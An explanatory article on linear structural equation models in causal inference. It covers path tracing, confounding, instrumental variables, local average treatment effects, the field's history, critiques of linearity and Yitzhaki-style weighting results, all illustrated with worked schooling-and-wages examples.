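# Linear models in causal inference and the theory of nonlinear causal discovery

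## What a linear causal model says

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, such as how wages would change if everyone stayed in school a year longer. When researchers can't run experiments, they usually fit linear equations, in which each extra unit of a cause adds the same fixed amount to the effect. Chen and Pearl, in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, describe structural equation models, which are often used in linear form, as the dominant research paradigm in the quantitative behavioral sciences. Few researchers who fit linear equations believe that the world is linear. A separate body of theory, nonlinear causal discovery, shows that under certain conditions the shape of a nonlinear relationship between two variables reveals which one causes the other, but applied researchers seldom use it. Both approaches start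 from the same kind of model, which can be explained with three variables.

### Schooling, ability and wages

Take a person's ability (A), schooling (S) and wage (W). Suppose that abler people stay in school longer, that ability also raises wages directly, and that schooling raises wages. To keep the arithmetic short, measure each variable in standard deviations from its average, so that every variable has mean zero and variance one. With invented numbers, the model is:

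```
A = U_A
S = 0.5 A + U_S
W = 0.3 S + 0.4 A + U_W
```

Each U is a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable on the left. A structural causal model is a set of equations like these, one per variable, each stating how the variable's direct causes and a noise term produce it. When the right side of every equation is a weighted sum, the model is a linear structural equation model, and the weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 here) are its structural coefficients.

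The equals sign needs care. Algebra allows anyone to rearrange the wage equation so that schooling stands alone on the left, but the rearranged equation has no causal meaning, since a pay rise does not put extra years of school into somebody's past. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2011), in *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, suggests writing an assignment symbol (:=) instead, or drawing a diagram beside the equations. That diagram is the causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects:

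```
              ability
             /       \
        0.5 /         \ 0.4
           v           v
     schooling ----> wages
                0.3
```

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow from schooling to wages allows for an effect, which could be zero, while omitting the arrow from wages to schooling rules one out.

Suppose a government fixes everyone's schooling at some value s. In the model, this means replacing the schooling equation with S = s and leaving the other two equations unchanged. Ability and noise still average zero, so the expected wage is 0.3s, and one more unit of schooling raises it by 0.3. The structural coefficient is a prediction about this kind of intervention, and it holds only if the intervention leaves the wage equation unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, call this property autonomy. Autonomy can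 fail. For example, employers might stop paying extra for a degree if everyone had one.

Regressing wages on schooling alone gives a slope of 0.5, which is not the causal effect of schooling. People with one more unit of schooling have on average 0.5 more units of ability, and each unit of ability raises wages by 0.4, so ability adds 0.2 to the 0.3 that schooling itself contributes. The slope of 0.5 is fine for predicting a stranger's wage from their schooling, but the government needs to know how wages would change if it changed schooling. Ability is a confounder here, a common cause of the treatment (schooling) and the outcome (wages).

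If the researcher includes ability in the regression, the slope on schooling drops to 0.3. *Linear Models* (Pearl, 2013) derives this result for any coefficients. If α is the effect of schooling on wages, β the effect of ability on wages and γ the effect of ability on schooling, the slope is α + βγ when the regression omits ability and α when it includes it. The two slopes can differ in sign, which is a linear version of Simpson's paradox. For example, if schooling lowered wages by 0.1, the regression that omits ability would still show a slope of +0.1.

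People also confuse the noise in a structural equation with the residuals of a regression, which are the gaps between the fitted line and the data. The fitting procedure makes the residuals uncorrelated with the explanatory variables. But the noise, as Pearl stresses, consists of real things such as genes and family circumstances, which may well be correlated with schooling. So a researcher who finds that the residuals are uncorrelated with schooling cannot conclude that there is no confounding.

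### Adding up the paths

Ability affects wages both directly and through schooling. The direct effect is 0.4. A unit of ability adds half a unit of schooling, and each unit of schooling adds 0.3 to wages, so the effect through schooling is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The total effect is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. The general rule is to multiply the coefficients along each path that follows the arrows from cause to effect, then add the products. Substituting the schooling equation into the wage equation gives the same answer, which justifies the rule.

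Correlations obey a similar rule, which the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out around 1920. It also includes paths that go backward along arrows to a common cause and then forward again, but it excludes any path on which two arrowheads meet. Schooling and wages therefore correlate at 0.3 (the causal path) plus 0.5 × 0.4 (the path through ability), or 0.5. Confounding is the part of a correlation that comes from the backward paths, here 0.2. Ability and schooling correlate at just 0.5, because two arrowheads meet at wages on the other path between them.

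The rule also shows why coefficients in the same regression can measure different kinds of effect. Suppose a regression of wages on schooling and ability gives coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4. The 0.3 is schooling's total effect, because the model puts nothing between schooling and wages. But the 0.4 is only ability's direct effect, which excludes its effect through schooling. A direct effect also depends on which variables the model includes. In Chen and Pearl's example, an elite college raises salaries partly by making students better qualified and partly through its reputation with employers. If 0.2 of schooling's 0.3 came through skills, adding a measure of skills to the model would reduce schooling's direct effect to 0.1, although nothing in the labor market had changed.

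Controlling for more variables is not always safer. In a simpler model, schooling raises wages by 0.3 without any confounding, and wages raise the value of a person's house by 0.7. If house value is added to the regression of wages on schooling, the slope on schooling falls from 0.3 to 0.16, according to a formula in Pearl's paper. This happens because house value is a consequence of wages, and holding it fixed distorts the comparison.

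### When data can supply the coefficient

If ability is not measured, the data give only the slope of 0.5, and infinitely many combinations of causal effect and confounding add up to 0.5. A bigger sample would only make the estimate of the slope more precise. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949) separated two steps: inferring the joint distribution from the observations, and inferring the structural equations from that distribution. Sample size matters for the first step, and identification concerns the second. A causal quantity is identified if, given stated assumptions, one could compute it exactly from unlimited data. The model above identifies the effect of schooling only when ability is measured.

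An instrument can sometimes correct the estimate. It is a variable that affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome. A scholarship lottery might qualify. If winning a scholarship raises schooling by 0.2, path tracing gives a covariance of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 between winning and wages, since the lottery has no other connection to wages. Dividing 0.06 by 0.2 gives the effect of schooling on wages, 0.3, without using ability. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the lottery affects wages only through schooling, which the data alone cannot establish.

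### What the linear form assumes

The wage equation makes several strong assumptions, the first of which is that the slope is constant. An extra unit of schooling raises the expected wage by 0.3 both for someone who left school early and for someone finishing a doctorate. This rules out diminishing returns, thresholds (such as a diploma that raises wages only on completion) and effects that change direction. The marginal effect is the change in the expected outcome per unit of a small change in the cause, at a given value of the cause. In the linear model it is 0.3 everywhere. Adding the term −0.05S² to the equation would make it 0.3 − 0.1S, which is 0.4 at one standard deviation below average schooling and 0.2 at one above.

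The model also assumes that causes add up without interacting. The effect of schooling is 0.3 whatever the person's ability, so the model can't represent able students gaining more from a year in class. Adding a term such as 0.1 × S × A would make the effect 0.5 for someone two standard deviations above average in ability and 0.1 for someone two below. Wages would still rise in a straight line with schooling at each level of ability, but the slope would depend on ability, so straight-line effects don't guarantee additivity.

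People with the same measured ability may also differ in unrecorded ways, and the linear model assumes that schooling has the same effect on their wages too. Pearl calls this assumption "effect homogeneity" and remarks that it may rule out applications where subpopulations differ profoundly. The noise term shifts each person's wage up or down, but it never multiplies schooling, so it can't change schooling's effect. If schooling had an average effect of 0.3 but raised wages for most people and lowered them for some, the linear model would not hold.

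The remaining assumption needed for regression to recover 0.3 is that the noise in the wage equation is unrelated to schooling and ability. This assumption can fail even when every relationship is linear. For example, if unmeasured family connections both keep people in school and get them good jobs, the noise terms of schooling and wages might have a covariance of 0.15. The slope on schooling, with ability held constant, would then be 0.5 instead of 0.3.

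The graph also usually contains no cycles, which rules out feedback such as higher wages paying for more schooling, which then raises wages again. Another common condition is that outcomes are approximately normal, which Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis* lists among the method's requirements. Normality matters for some statistical tests, but it doesn't affect the causal meaning of a coefficient.

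### Keeping the arrows and dropping the lines

It is possible to keep the causal content of the model and discard its linearity. Pearl's nonparametric version of the wage example reads:

```
A = f_A(U_A)
S = f_S(A, U_S)
W = f_W(S, A, U_W)
```

The functions can take any form, including curves, steps and products. The graph is the same as in the linear model, because it records only which variables appear in which function, and an intervention still means replacing one equation. But an effect is no longer a single number. The effect of a unit of schooling may depend on the starting point and on the person, so a researcher has to specify which effect they want. There are also no coefficients to multiply along paths.

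Wang and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a job-training program, in which education and motivation affect both enrollment and later employment. To find the average effect, one compares enrolled and unenrolled people with the same education and motivation, repeats this for every combination of the two, and averages the differences over the whole population. Both groups must include people with every combination. In a linear model the differences are all equal, so one regression coefficient gives the average effect.

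The nonparametric version drops the assumptions of a constant slope, additivity and equal effects. But enrollment and employment must still have no hidden common causes for this comparison to recover the causal effect.

### From guinea pigs to LISREL

Linear causal models came long before nonlinear ones. In work beginning in 1918, Wright tried to determine how much heredity and environment accounted for the coat patterns of guinea pigs (Dong 2024, *Wright’s path analysis*). He drew a diagram with arrows into each animal's coat from its genes, the environment it shared with its litter, and irregularities in its development. With independent causes, the squared coefficients on these three arrows had to sum to one. The correlation between littermates gave another equation, Mendel's laws supplied the coefficients linking parents to offspring, and Wright solved for the remaining coefficients.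 In a randomly mating group, heredity accounted for 42.2 percent of the variation and developmental irregularity for 57.5 percent, which left almost nothing for the shared environment.

Wright assumed linear, additive effects with no feedback or interaction. In 1922 his one notable critic, Henry Niles, objected to the diagrams rather than to these assumptions. Niles argued that no simple diagram drawn in advance could truly represent the causes at work, because each cause has causes of its own and the chain has no natural end. Wright answered that isolating part of the universe works well enough in practice. Dong thinks the objection was a genuine challenge and that the proper answer came only later, when it was argued that a limited diagram is legitimate if its noise terms are effectively independent of one another. That answer seems right, though it depends on an assumption that is often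 hard to check.

In economics, Wright's father Philip used structural equations in 1928 to develop the method of instruments. In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo studied systems in which several equations hold at once, as when price and quantity each depend on the other through supply and demand. The graph of such a system has a cycle. The survey *Haavelmo’s Contributions to Simultaneous-Equations Estimation* (2014) traces the methodology to the first two of six papers he contributed between 1943 and 1947. Haavelmo also distinguished the definition of a causal parameter from its identification, a point central to *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*. For example, the effect of schooling on wages is defined in the model even when no data could determine it.

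Few researchers used path analysis until the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan revived it in 1966. In the 1970s, the statistician Karl Jöreskog developed the program LISREL ("linear structural relations") with Dag Sörbom. LISREL combined Wright's equations with factor analysis, so a model could include variables nobody observes directly, such as intelligence inferred from several test scores.

As the software spread, researchers interpreted the coefficients causally less often. Pearl blames computing power, which distanced users from the logic of their models, and the use of the same equals sign in regressions and structural equations. In 1987 the psychometrician Bengt Muthén wrote that it would be healthy if more researchers gave up terms such as cause and effect.

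### Estimating an effect and discovering a graph

So far the graph has been a premise. Wright took his from the biology of inheritance, and the wage example took its arrows from common sense. Measuring how much one variable changes another, when the relevant part of the causal graph is assumed known, is effect estimation. Causal discovery means inferring the graph itself from data, and it is much harder to get started on, as the same example shows. The wage model implies three correlations: 0.5 between ability and schooling, 0.55 between ability and wages, 0.5 between schooling and wages. Here is another model:

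```
A = U_A
W = 0.55 A + U_W
S = 0.32 A + 0.32 W + U_S
```

In this model, wages come first and people spend them on education. The model implies the same three correlations, up to rounding, but schooling has no effect on wages. If the noise is normally distributed, the correlations are the only evidence the data provide, so no sample, however large, can distinguish the two models.

Duncan wrote in 1966 that path analysis deals with interpretation and is not meant as a method for discovering causes. Wang and colleagues note that researchers may still be able to distinguish graphs that imply the same independences among their variables by assuming something about the shape of the functions.

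## Why applied researchers choose linear models

A researcher who assumes that an effect has the same size everywhere needs to estimate only one number, and a single good comparison can be enough. Without that assumption, the same data often leave the effect undetermined or give an estimate too imprecise to use. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, describe linearity and normally distributed noise as mathematically convenient but not always realistic.

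### One effect from one ratio

The scholarship lottery recovered the effect of schooling by dividing one covariance by another. Write the wage equation as W = βS + U, where U stands for everything else that affects wages, including unmeasured ability. The lottery result Z is unrelated to U, so

```
Cov(Z, W) = β Cov(Z, S) + Cov(Z, U) = β Cov(Z, S)
```

and dividing by Cov(Z, S) leaves β. The calculation moves β outside the covariance, which is legitimate only if β is the same number for every person and at every level of schooling. Suppose the wage equation contains a squared term, W = aS + bS² + U. The lottery then gives Cov(Z, W) = a Cov(Z, S) + b Cov(Z, S²), which is one equation with two unknowns. A lottery with several sizes of prize could supply a second equation, but a curve of unknown shape might need many more.

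Linearity also lets researchers check their instruments. If two variables both qualify as instruments for schooling, each gives a ratio. Bollen and Pearl (2012) explain in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models* that the two ratios should be equal if the model is right, so a clear difference is evidence against the model.

### When people respond differently

The simple ratio becomes harder to interpret when a treatment affects people differently. Suppose a lottery offers a free year of college. Half the people take the year if they win and skip it if they lose, while the other half make the same choice either way. The year raises hourly pay by $2 for the first group and by $6 for the second.

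Because the draw is random, winners and losers are alike on average beforehand. Afterward, the share of people who take the year is 0.5 higher among winners, and winners' average pay is 0.5 × $2 = $1 higher. People who ignore the lottery add nothing to either difference. Dividing the difference in pay by the difference in shares gives an estimate of $1 / 0.5 = $2, while the average effect in the whole population is $4. More data would only make the $2 estimate more precise. The linear model fails because it assumes the year has the same effect on everyone. Curvature plays no part, since people either take the year or don't.

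The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved in 1994 what the ratio measures in such cases. Take an instrument and a treatment that each have two values, yes and no. Assume that the instrument is as good as random, that it affects the outcome only through the treatment, that it changes the treatment for some people, and that it never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. Then

```
E(W | Z=1) − E(W | Z=0)
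-----------------------  =  E[ W(1) − W(0) | compliers ]
E(S | Z=1) − E(S | Z=0)
```

Here W(1) is what a person would earn with the extra year, and W(0) is what the same person would earn without it. Compliers are people who take the year only if they win. The right side is the local average treatment effect. The equation holds because winning changes nothing for people who would always take the year or never take it, so they drop out of both differences. The numerator is then the compliers' share of the population times their average effect, and the denominator is their share.

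The condition that winning must not move people in opposite directions is easy to overlook. Suppose winning leads 60 percent of people to take the year, which raises their pay by $2 each, and leads another 20 percent to give it up, which lowers their pay by $6 each. Average pay rises by $1.20 because of the first group and falls by $1.20 because of the second, so the ratio is zero, even though the year would raise the pay of everyone in both groups.

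Imbens and Angrist replaced the assumption of equal effects with a weaker one, but the resulting estimate applies only to people whose treatment the instrument changes. In the first example, $2 correctly predicts the gain per additional student from offering more scholarships of the same kind. It would be too low for a law that made the year compulsory, if the law also reached people whom no scholarship had persuaded. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) reports the common criticism that credible causal estimates often apply only to narrow groups or settings.

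Unequal effects also make it harder to compare two instruments. A second lottery that changed schooling for only the other half of the population would give a ratio of $6. A researcher who saw $2 and $6 might conclude that one lottery was a bad instrument, when in fact both were valid and the assumption of equal effects was false. With many levels of schooling, or with control variables in the regression, the ratio becomes a more complicated average.

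### Feedback and hidden factors

Linear equations also make feedback manageable, as in the supply-and-demand systems that Haavelmo studied. Let Z measure good growing weather, which affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it:

```
demand:  Q = −2P + U_D
supply:  Q = P + 3Z + U_S
```

The price adjusts until demand equals supply, which gives P = (U_D − U_S)/3 − Z. A one-unit improvement in the weather therefore lowers the price by 1 and, by the demand equation, raises the quantity by 2. Dividing 2 by −1 gives −2, the slope of demand. Regressing quantity on price would not give this slope, because the price depends on the noise in demand. If the weather and both noise terms are independent with variance one, the regression slope is about −1.73.

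Two straight lines with different slopes cross exactly once, so a linear model of supply and demand always yields one price. Curves may cross several times or never. For example, if workers work fewer hours once wages are high enough, the supply curve for labor bends backward and can meet the demand curve twice, in which case the equations alone don't determine the wage.

Linearity also makes it possible to estimate the coefficients on unobserved variables in LISREL models. Suppose three tests each reflect a person's intelligence plus an independent error, with everything in standard units. In a linear model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their coefficients on intelligence. If tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.42, the square of test 1's coefficient is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The coefficient is 0.8, and the same calculation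 gives 0.7 for test 2 and 0.6 for test 3.

With a fourth test, researchers can check the model against data. If the model is correct, the correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4. Bollen and Pearl describe a statistical test built on such equalities and note that it works only for linear models.

Researchers can answer some causal questions without assuming linearity. Suppose schooling raises wages only by improving skills, which researchers can measure, and unmeasured ability affects schooling and wages but has no direct effect on skills. In a linear model, the effect of schooling on wages is its effect on skills times the effect of skills on wages, with schooling held constant in the second regression. Bollen and Pearl show that researchers can also compute the effect for functions of any shape, by averaging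 over the levels of schooling and skill instead of multiplying two coefficients. How much researchers gain from linearity therefore depends on the causal graph. The gain is large when there is a hidden confounder and a single instrument, but in this example linearity only simplifies the arithmetic.

### Small samples and single numbers

Even when researchers could estimate an effect from unlimited data without assuming linearity, their real samples may be too small. *So Many Choices*, Keele and Grieve's guide for health researchers, divides the error in an estimated effect into hidden bias from unmeasured confounders or measurement error, misspecification bias from an equation of the wrong form, and statistical noise. Researchers who use a linear equation accept a higher risk of misspecification bias to reduce the noise.

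Their main example shows why researchers accept this tradeoff. It concerns whether a right heart catheter, a monitoring device, affected deaths within six months among 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had one. The data include more than twenty characteristics of each patient's condition. Just ten yes/no characteristics would divide the patients into 1,024 groups, with fewer than six patients per group on average. Many groups would lack either treated or untreated patients, so the two could not be compared within those groups. A linear equation without interactions needs only twelve coefficients for the same ten characteristics: one for each characteristic, one for the treatment and an intercept.

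The equation also gives usable standard errors in modest samples. In the wage model, a regression on 400 people would estimate the effect of schooling with a standard error of about 0.046, so a 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 0.21 to 0.39. Quadrupling the sample would halve the interval's width. For a function of ten variables assumed only to be smooth, standard theory implies that halving the typical error takes about 128 times as much data. Researchers who want only an average effect can often manage with far less, but most studies have too little data to estimate the whole function.

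This problem is especially severe for macroeconomists, who can't collect more history. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, write that typical macroeconomic samples are too small to estimate an unrestricted effect curve accurately. They attribute the appeal of linear methods to simplicity and to the difficulty of clearly detecting nonlinear relationships in such data. But they also report that theorists and policymakers consider nonlinearity important, and that many policy debates center on whether an effect depends on the state of the economy.

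A linear model also gives results that are easy to report. If a central bank's surprise quarter-point rate increase lowers output by some amount a year later, a half-point increase lowers it by twice as much and a quarter-point cut raises it by the same amount, in booms and recessions alike. One number per time horizon is enough to describe the effect. In a nonlinear model, the effect can depend on the size and direction of the change, the starting point, and whatever else happens before and after. Economists use estimated effects as targets when they calibrate theoretical models, and a single number works well as a target. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller also defend some linear estimates, arguing that they average the true effects even when the true relationship is nonlinear.

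### How common linear methods are

Surveys of published research mostly count methods, and a study can use linear regression without assuming that a relationship is linear. For example, a regression that compares treated and untreated people, with no other variables, fits the two group averages exactly and assumes nothing about the shape of a curve. The surveys are still a better guide to practice than general impressions.

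Feng, Wang and Zhou (2026) reviewed 3,125 empirical economics papers from 2014 to 2018 by hand for *Data Types and Empirical Methods in 27 Top Economics Journals*. Among papers using microdata, which cover many people or firms over at most a few periods, nearly half used two-stage least squares. This method, the regression version of the instrument ratio, fits a linear equation that predicts the treatment from the instrument, then fits another linear equation that relates the outcome to the predicted treatment. About a quarter used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group.

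Researchers often estimate difference-in-differences with a linear regression that has a separate intercept for each unit and each period. Feng and colleagues cite a count by the economists Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille, who found such regressions in 26 of the 100 most-cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019. Methods that don't fix the shape of the curve also ranked among the ten most frequent techniques in microdata papers. The period ends before machine learning became common in economics, so the current mix of methods may differ.

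According to *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, 63 percent of applied microeconomics papers mentioned experimental or quasi-experimental methods as of 2024, compared with 47 percent in finance and 39 percent in macroeconomics and other fields. Quasi-experimental methods use situations that resemble an experiment, such as lotteries or policy changes. Their spread shows that economists now rely less on the form of an equation to justify causal claims, though the equation they fit may still be linear.

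Political science has moved in the same direction. Torreblanca and colleagues used large language models to classify 91,632 articles from 156 journals. They called a study model-based if its causal claim rested mainly on modeling assumptions, such as linearity, additivity or a particular distribution. Among explanatory quantitative studies, the model-based share fell from 57 percent in 2003 to 39 percent in 2023, while the share based on research designs rose from 15 to 40 percent. In 2023, 44 percent of the design-based papers were survey experiments, which usually measure how a piece of information changes people's answers. The model-based category includes more than linear models, so the 39 percent figure doesn't estimate how many studies assume linearity.

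The evidence is thinner for medicine. *Application of causal inference methods in individual-participant data meta-analyses in medicine* (Hufstedler, Mauer and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 studies from 2009, 2014 and 2019 that pooled patient records to answer causal questions about non-randomized exposures. Of these, 26 used standard regression. Most reported odds ratios or hazard ratios, which usually come from regressions that are linear on a logarithmic scale. In these models, each extra unit of exposure multiplies the odds or the hazard by the same factor, unless the researcher adds a curved term.

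For psychology and sociology, Bollen and Pearl point to the many journals that publish structural equation models and to an email list with over 3,000 subscribers in 2012. That indicates a large community, but not what share of causal studies use linear equations.

### Habit or knowledge

None of these benefits is a reason to think that effects are linear. The statistician David Freedman pressed this point in *As Others See Us* (1987), a case study of path analysis. He examined the first chapter of Keith Hope's book of the same name, which compared social mobility in Scotland and the United States. The Scottish data followed nearly 600 boys from age 11, in 1947, until 1964. Hope's model had two linear equations. One explained a boy's education by his IQ and his father's occupation, and the other explained the boy's eventual occupation by those two variables and his education. From the coefficients,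 Hope concluded that Scotland was more meritocratic than the United States.

Freedman asked why these variables should be linearly related and observed, "Nowhere does Hope ask this question." The Scottish data measured education on a seven-point scale of school tracks, and Freedman thought a linear effect of such a scale was hard to take seriously. The top track might also help brighter boys more than others, which an additive equation rules out. He did not blame Hope in particular, since nearly everyone made the same assumption.

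Freedman gave an example of how a linear model can mislead. In it, X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = X². The best-fitting line has a slope of zero, which suggests that changing X has no effect on Y, although X determines Y completely.

Freedman contrasted path analysis with the use for which Carl Friedrich Gauss developed least squares. Astronomers had lost the asteroid Ceres when it came too close to the Sun. Gauss took the equations of its orbit from Newtonian mechanics, replaced them with linear approximations, and estimated the resulting error. Astronomers then found Ceres where he predicted. Freedman saw no comparable theory behind path analysis's equations for education and jobs.

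Modelers often answer that every model is an approximation. Freedman replied that the differences between Hope's two countries were small enough for errors in the model to matter. When Hope added personality and qualifications to the equations in earlier work, the direct effect of education on occupation fell from 0.47 to 0.23. Freedman accepted regression as a way to summarize data. He found it interesting, for instance, that IQ, education and father's occupation left about 70 percent of the variation in occupational status unexplained in both countries. But he objected to the step from such a summary to a causal model. A decade later, in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, Freedman (1997) judged that the attempt to deduce causes with regression models had not succeeded.

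The sociologist Andrew Abbott made a broader criticism in his 1988 essay "Transcending General Linear Reality". He argued that sociologists had come to treat the assumptions of linear models as facts about society, including the assumptions that a variable has the same effect in every context and that the order of events makes no difference. The wage model, for example, predicts the same wage for two equally able people with the same total years of schooling, even if one studied without a break and the other left school, worked for ten years and then returned. Replacing the line with a curve in total years of schooling would not fix this. A modeler could add a variable for interrupted schooling, but would first have to suspect that interruptions matter.

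Bollen and Pearl answer several criticisms of structural equation models. Like Duncan, they deny that the method is meant to discover causes. A researcher supplies causal assumptions and data, and the method estimates the size of the effects and tests what the assumptions imply about the data. Freedman had complained that path analysis neither derives the causal theory from data nor tests any major part of it. Bollen and Pearl reply that no analysis can derive a causal theory from nonexperimental data, and that structural equation modeling tests every testable implication of the theory.

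This reply is correct about the method, but it fails as a defense of Hope's model. The four variables gave six correlations for each country, and Freedman counted six parameters in the model. The model could therefore match any six correlations, so the usual tests of fit could not reject it. Researchers can check for curvature in other ways, such as plotting the residuals, but Freedman reported that path analysts seldom did so.

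Bollen and Pearl note that structural equation models can also accommodate curves, interactions and yes/no outcomes, so researchers who use them don't have to use linear equations. But that doesn't answer Freedman's complaint, which was about what researchers did in practice. Bollen and Pearl also distinguish assumptions by how far an experiment could test them. A controlled experiment can show whether the average outcome rises in a straight line with the treatment, but they hold that no test on a population can establish that the treatment has the same effect on every individual, because that would require knowing how each person would have fared under a different treatment.

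Pearl defends linear models differently, as a "microscope" for causal reasoning. Because the algebra is simple, a researcher can see exactly how a mistake arises and how large it is. Suppose a researcher who can't measure ability controls for the scholarship lottery when regressing wages on schooling, because the lottery predicts schooling well. If the lottery's effect on schooling is c, controlling for it multiplies the bias from ability by 1/(1 − c²). With c = 0.6, the bias grows from 0.2 to about 0.31, and the estimated effect of schooling rises from 0.5 to 0.61, further from the true 0.3. The bias grows because the control removes the part of schooling that came from the lottery, which was the part free of confounding.

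Researchers can use linear models this way without believing that wages are linear in schooling. Pearl writes that many causal problems came to light in linear models before researchers understood them in general. A linear model can show that controlling for a variable is dangerous, but the size of the bias it gives is correct only where the effects are linear and the same for everyone.

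## What a straight-line coefficient measures when the truth is curved

In Freedman's example, where Y = X², the regression line is flat, and its slope of zero equals the average marginal effect of X between −1 and 1. The marginal effect is 2X, which is negative when X is below zero and positive when X is above it. In 1996 the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki published a general version of this result, showing that the slope of a regression line is a weighted average of the marginal effects along the true curve. Many defenses of linear methods rest on this theorem, and how well it supports them depends on the weights.

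### Yitzhaki's theorem

Let T be a cause that varies continuously, with mean μ, and let g(t) be the average outcome among people with T = t. Assume for now that T is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome, as in an experiment that assigns doses at random. The steepness of the curve at t, written g′(t), is then the marginal effect at t. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, states the theorem as

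```
slope = ∫ w(t) g′(t) dt
w(t)  = P(T > t) × E[T − μ | T > t] / Var(T)
```

We can derive the weights by approximating the curve as a sum of many small steps. The step at t adds its height to the outcome of everyone whose T exceeds t and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The regression slope is the covariance of the outcome with T, divided by the variance of T. Because covariances add, the slope is the sum of the steps' contributions, and the step at t contributes its height times w(t).

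The numerator of w(t) adds up how far everyone above t lies from the mean. As t falls from the top of the range toward the mean, the sum includes more people with above-average values and grows. Below the mean, it adds people with below-average values and shrinks to zero. The weights are therefore never negative, and they peak at the mean of the cause. They also sum to one, because the regression slope must be one when the true relationship is a straight line with a slope of one.

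Weights that peak at the mean can still be far from people's actual shares of the population. Suppose exposure to a pollutant follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most people have little exposure and a few have a lot. The harm is Y = T² plus noise, which makes the marginal effect 2t. The share of people near exposure t is proportional to exp(−t), and the formula gives

```
w(t)                    = t exp(−t)
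slope                   = ∫ 2t × t exp(−t) dt = 4
average marginal effect = ∫ 2t × exp(−t) dt   = 2
```

The slope is twice the average marginal effect because the regression weights each person's marginal effect by their exposure. People with exposure above 2 are 14 percent of the population but get 41 percent of the weight. For the other 86 percent, the marginal effect is below the slope of 4.

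If T instead followed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the slope would be 2, exactly the average marginal effect. The rate of change of the normal density f at t is −(t − μ)f(t)/Var(T). Adding up (s − μ)f(s) over all values s above t therefore gives Var(T) × f(t). Dividing by the variance leaves f(t), so the slope weights each value of T by its share of the population. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller note that the theorem then reduces to an older result called Stein's lemma. For the curve Y = T², the slope equals the average marginal effect under any symmetric distribution, which is why the two also agree in Freedman's example.

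If T is related to other causes of the outcome, the theorem still describes the slope, but g′(t) is no longer a causal effect. Kunievsky extends the theorem to regressions with control variables. When the average of T changes linearly with the controls, the coefficient is a weighted average of marginal effects, with more weight on groups where T varies more. When that relationship is curved, the coefficient can also contain a bias.

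### Treatments that people either get or don't

Similar weights appear even when the treatment has only two values and its effect therefore cannot be curved. Suppose a population has two strata of equal size, and treatment is random within each. In the first stratum, half the people are treated, and treatment raises the outcome by 1. In the second, a tenth are treated, and treatment raises the outcome by 5. The average effect across the population is 3.

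A researcher regresses the outcome on the treatment and an indicator for the stratum. This is equivalent to subtracting each stratum's average from both variables and then fitting one line. In a stratum with treatment probability p and effect τ, the treatment has variance p(1 − p), and its covariance with the outcome is p(1 − p)τ. Adding up the covariances and dividing by the added-up variances, with q for each stratum's share of the population, gives

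```
slope = Σ q p(1 − p) τ  /  Σ q p(1 − p)
      = (0.25 × 1 + 0.09 × 5) / (0.25 + 0.09)
      ≈ 2.06
```

Joshua Angrist derived these weights in a 1998 study of how military service affects earnings. They make sense if the effect is the same in every stratum. With 100 people per stratum, a comparison of 50 treated with 50 untreated people is 25/9 times as precise as a comparison of 10 with 90, and regression combines the two to minimize statistical noise. But when the effects differ between strata, regression no longer estimates the average effect.

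The estimate of 2.06 is, however, the average effect for some group of people. Poirier and Słoczyński (2024), in *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands*, prove that if effects can vary across strata in any way, such a group is certain to exist only when no weight is negative. They also calculate its maximum size. In the example, the largest such group contains everyone in the first stratum and a random 36 percent of the second, or 68 percent of the population. If a tenth of a population gets the treatment and the treatment probability reaches one half for some people, the regression coefficient can represent at most 36 percent of the population.

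### Small groups get large weights

In the example, 30 percent of the population gets the treatment. The average effect is 1.67 for treated people and 3.57 for untreated people. To get 2.06 from these two numbers, one has to put 79 percent of the weight on the treated, although they are the smaller group. Słoczyński (2020), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, proves that this reversal is general. If ρ is the treated share of the population, then

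```
slope = w × (average effect on the treated)
        + (1 − w) × (average effect on the untreated)

w = (1 − ρ)V₀ / [ρV₁ + (1 − ρ)V₀]
```

where V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the treatment probability among treated and untreated people. When the two variances are equal, w is simply 1 − ρ, the untreated share. The causal reading requires that treatment be as good as random given the controls, and that average outcomes with and without treatment each change linearly with the treatment probability. Słoczyński calls the linearity condition restrictive.

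The reversal can help a researcher. In the 1970s a job-training experiment, the National Supported Work program, raised participants' annual earnings by $1,794. Economists have since tried to reproduce that figure by comparing the participants with people from a national survey. One regression gives $794, which Słoczyński splits into a weighted average of two estimated effects, $928 for the trainees and −$6,840 for everyone else. Trainees make up 1.1 percent of the sample but get 98.3 percent of the weight, so the estimate is close to the effect on trainees, which is what the experiment measured. The negative figure is not very trustworthy because few people in the survey resemble the trainees, but it shows how far the regression estimate is from an average effect over the whole sample.

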